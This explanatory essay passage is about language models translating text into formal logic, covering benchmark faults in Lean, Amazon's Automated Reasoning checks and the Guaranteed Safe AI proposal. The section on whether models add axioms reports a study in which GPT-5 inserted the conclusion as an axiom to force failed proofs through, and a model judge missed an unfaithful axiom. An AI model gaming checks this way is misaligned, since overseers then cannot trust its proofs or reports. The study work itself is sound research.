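1. The model receives a sentence, its formula and the meanings of the predicates. It answers "yes" if the formula is right, "no" if it is wrong, and "?" if it is unsure or the sentence is ambiguous.
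2. Unless the answer is "yes", the model writes a replacement formula.
3. A person reviews any unreadable answers, then the "?" items, then the "no" items, and the "yes" items only if there is time.

With Gemma, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after the person reviewed about 20% of the items, and MALLS did after about 5%. A person would need to review 76% of the items if they went through the original datasets in random order.

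Part of this saving comes from the replacements. If Gemma retranslates every FOLIO sentence, reviewing 61% of the results in random order is enough, so 61% is the fairer comparison. The "person" was a simulation that corrected every wrong formula it reviewed. Real reviewers would do worse, given that the two in the audit initially disagreed about 9% of FOLIO's formulas.

The procedure misses wrong formulas that the model approves. Gemma answered "yes" to about half of the items, and over 97% of those were right. In FOLIO, that could leave about four wrong formulas among nearly 140 approved ones. Weaker models leave more. Across all three models, the accuracy of approved formulas in FOLIO and MALLS averages about 90%. GPT-4o-mini also saved less work, since a person had to review at least 46% of FOLIO to reach the same target.

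Gemma sorted the formulas significantly worse when the prompt told it to assume that a formula was wrong unless it looked for a flaw and found none.

### Machine-checked proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematicians' formulas have the same problem. Researchers test AI provers on benchmarks of theorems written for the proof assistant Lean. Lean's kernel checks only that each proof establishes the formal statement, but people often treat the benchmarks as reliable because of this check. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five benchmarks in 13 released versions, with about 10,000 problems in total.

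The programs produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a machine could confirm a serious fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or assumptions that contradict each other. Some mistakes are counted more than once because versions of the same benchmark share problems. Half of the 398 come from a single benchmark, ProverBench, which stated 199 statements as axioms that a prover could cite without proof.

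Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing any number by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. Other faults were already in the textbook problem. ProverBench includes an equation that had two variables swapped before it was translated, so no faithful translation of it could be true.

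A surprisingly easy proof can reveal a bad translation. An AI system called Aristotle solved problem 124 from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its proof was trivial because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the difference.

Such faults can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. On ProofNet, another of the benchmarks, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the scores.

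The proof check can also fail. A bug in an older version of Lean let proofs appear to succeed without passing the kernel, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to find faults in 92 problems, one type of fault at a time. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Gemma, by contrast, had rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO. The two results are compatible because the Lean prompts were designed to miss as few faults as possible and the mathematics was harder. Given this difference, a team can't assume its model will raise few false alarms. Brunello and colleagues recommend checking this on a small sample before using their procedure on new data.

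### Whether models add axioms to reach an answer

A model that writes both the axioms and the proof could make any proof succeed by adding a convenient axiom. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They had the models write answers in Lean to 303 reasoning problems, 203 of them from FOLIO.

First, each model wrote the axioms and the proof together. In some runs, the researchers instructed it to prove that a conclusion was true, and in others that the same conclusion was false. Faithful axioms from a consistent story allow at most one of these proofs, so success at both is a warning sign that the axioms may be unfaithful. This rarely happened, and after the researchers excluded problems with dataset faults, at most four FOLIO problems in any condition had proofs in both directions. The models usually reported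 failure instead, even when the prompt included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

The researchers then split the task into two steps. The model first wrote the axioms, then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 attempts, mostly after a proof had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms only twice, but it had made its errors earlier, in the translation.

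One FOLIO story states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs another rule linking Tokyo to those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the sentence faithfully but couldn't finish the proof. It added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the sentence about Tokyo as one about the last Olympics, which made the premise identical to the conclusion and the proof immediate.

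GPT-5's change is easy to catch, because a proof checker rejects any axiom that isn't in the approved file. DeepSeek-R1's proof would pass this check, because the faulty axiom was in the file from the start. Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers used as a judge, also missed the axiom. The finding that models seldom force a proof when working in one step therefore covers only the kinds of change the researchers could detect.

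### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells the same division of labour as a product. A customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into what AWS calls a policy, a set of variables and rules. Each variable has a name, a type and a description in English. In AWS's parental-leave example, *isFullTime* is true or false, *tenureMonths* is a whole number, and the rule is:

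isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave

The rule has no quantifier because each check concerns one person's case.

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe software that splits a long document into pieces, translates them separately and then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Merging could introduce errors that nobody would find by reading the pieces. For example, if the software merged "months employed" with "months employed full-time", each rule about one would also apply to the other.

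When an employee puts a question to the employer's chatbot, language models translate the conversation into premises and claims. For a full-time employee with 18 months' service who hears that she is eligible, the premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true. A solver then compares these with the rules and returns a verdict:

| What the employee describes | What the chatbot answers | Verdict |
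|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | VALID: the claim follows |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | INVALID: the opposite follows |
| Part-time, 18 months | Not eligible | SATISFIABLE: neither follows |
| Full-time and also part-time | Eligible | IMPOSSIBLE: the premises contradict each other |

The part-time employee is in the same position as Bo. If the translations disagree, the verdict is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. By default, three models must agree.

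The solver can catch mistakes that language models make. An and colleagues describe a park with a low-season fee, a discount for seniors, a processing charge, a tax, and credits that cost 60 cents but count as a dollar. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she has enough to enter, and a chatbot answers no. Entry would cost her $35.75 in cash, but if she buys $15 of credit for $9, the total falls to about $35.34, even though using credits reduces her discount. Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer. The solver returned SATISFIABLE, with one case in which she can enter and one in which she can't.

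### How descriptions change a verdict

AWS calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy, because the language models use them to match words to variables. Suppose an employee writes that she has worked there for two years, and the description of *tenureMonths* is only "How long the employee has worked". A model may set the variable to 2 instead of 24, and the solver will report SATISFIABLE for a full-time employee who qualifies. A better description would include an instruction to convert years to months. The solver doesn't use the descriptions, but editing one can change the translation and therefore the verdict, even if every rule stays the same. Someone who reviewed only the rules would not know why the verdict changed.

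The check ignores anything that has no variable. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who wants to hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the tool may return VALID. AWS adds that the tool will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise. However, the tool only reports its findings and doesn't block anything, so the customer's software has to look for that list.

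AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* contains a small mistranslation. A comment above one sample rule describes "full-time employees with 12+ months", but the formula below it has tenureMonths > 12. Most people would take "12+" to include 12, so a full-time employee with exactly 12 months would be eligible under the comment but not under the formula. The rule is still a good example of how to write exceptions, which is what AWS uses it to show.

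Customers have several ways to find such errors before they use a policy. A report links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how well the policy covers and matches the document. The software translates the rules into English using fixed templates, so customers can read them without a second translation by a language model. It can also use the solver to generate situations that the rules allow, and customers decide whether each should be possible. AWS added automatically generated test questions in November 2025 and workflows for refining a policy in June 2026.

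As with tests that people write themselves, the customer has to judge the results by the handbook rather than by the rules.

### What the 99% figure measures

Amazon advertises "up to 99%" accuracy for the product. The technical paper, mostly by AWS staff, reports more than 99% on a measure that An and colleagues call soundness, which differs from the logical property of the same name. This measure is 100% minus the percentage of all decisions that were wrong approvals, so a tool that never approved anything would score 100%.

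Here are three of their results on one benchmark, with 1,689 decisions for Amazon's tool in its default setting:

| | Amazon's tool, three translations agree | Amazon's tool, one translation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Soundness" | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Answers approved | 179 | 344 | 671 |
| Approved but wrong | 10 | 27 | 49 |
| Share of correct answers approved | 14.9% | 28.0% | 55.0% |
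| Accuracy in the usual sense | 42.4% | 50.2% | 67.0% |

In the default setting, the tool approved about one in seven correct answers. Of its 179 approvals, 10 (5.6%) were wrong, compared with 7.3% of approvals by the language model working as a judge. The tool's approvals were therefore somewhat more reliable, but it approved far fewer answers. That may suit a bank that would rather send a question to a human than give a wrong answer, but it would not suit a chatbot that has to answer most questions itself.

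### Formulas that err on the safe side

Requiring several translations to agree catches only some errors, because models can misread a text in the same way, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 often did with the Chinese puzzles. Acar and Goldweber (2026), also at AWS, propose a different test in *Safe Autoformalization*. They argue that a formula need not match the text exactly if any error is in the harmless direction, which depends on how people use the formula.

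If the handbook requires "at least 12 months" and a rule requires more than 12, everyone who is eligible under the rule is also eligible under the handbook, so an employee can safely rely on the rule. But the rule isn't safe to enforce, because a program that checked managers' decisions against it would let a manager refuse Gil, who has exactly 12 months, and the handbook forbids that. A rule that made people eligible after 11 months would be safe to enforce in this sense, because it forbids every refusal that the handbook forbids, along with a few that the handbook allows.

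In their method, a language model writes several candidate formulas, and a solver sorts them by logical strength. To find one that is safe to enforce, the program starts with a strong candidate that meets the text's requirements and tries weaker ones. At each step, a language model judges only the cases that the weaker formula newly allows:

1. Going from 11 months to 12 allows managers to refuse a full-time employee with exactly 11 months. The handbook permits that, so the program continues.
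2. Going from "at least 12" to "more than 12" allows them to refuse one with exactly 12 months. The handbook forbids that, so the program stops and keeps "at least 12".

The second question is about Gil's case, which a person comparing the whole rule with the whole sentence could easily overlook.

On 20 security requirements that experts judged, the method never chose an unsafe formula, while a majority vote among translations chose one in 25% of cases. Asking the same model to judge each formula as a whole also led to an unsafe choice in 25% of cases, and rejected every candidate in another 30%. But with only 20 cases, a method that failed 10% of the time would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing them all. In a further 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only those that a model had flagged. They also proved that the method is safe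 if the language model never wrongly accepts a step, but nobody can prove that the model meets this condition.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want to rely on formal specifications where mistakes could be far more serious. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that a powerful AI system should come with a mathematical model of how its actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a number, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome.

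This approach is attractive because people can audit the specification and the model of the world, and a program can check the certificate, without anyone having to understand the AI system itself.

Kim and colleagues see a possible gap in this plan. If a language model translates safety requirements into logic, a proof can be valid even though the translation is unfaithful, and the translation is hard to verify independently. The capture-the-flag study of human auditors adds to the worry. People did especially badly when a specification allowed the outcome it was supposed to prevent, which is the kind of case an auditor of a safety specification has to find.

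Andrew Dickson and other critics have focused on the model of the world. They point out that a proof is about the model, and that nobody has a model of people or biology accurate enough to rule out every harm.

The proposal answers part of this criticism, because its guarantees are explicitly relative to a model that can include uncertainty. But a probability limit is no more reliable than the model it comes from. Acar and Goldweber's argument suggests a partial reply about the specification. A specification can be stricter than people intend and still be safe to enforce, so auditors need to look only for harms that it allows. But if it is much too strict, it may rule out every useful action, and the engineers will then be under pressure to weaken it.

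The proposal is most convincing for narrow applications. For a system that controls part of an electricity grid, engineers already have good models, and an auditor can compare a voltage limit with a published standard. No such standard exists for a requirement like "do not manipulate the operators", so auditors would first have to agree on what counts as manipulation.
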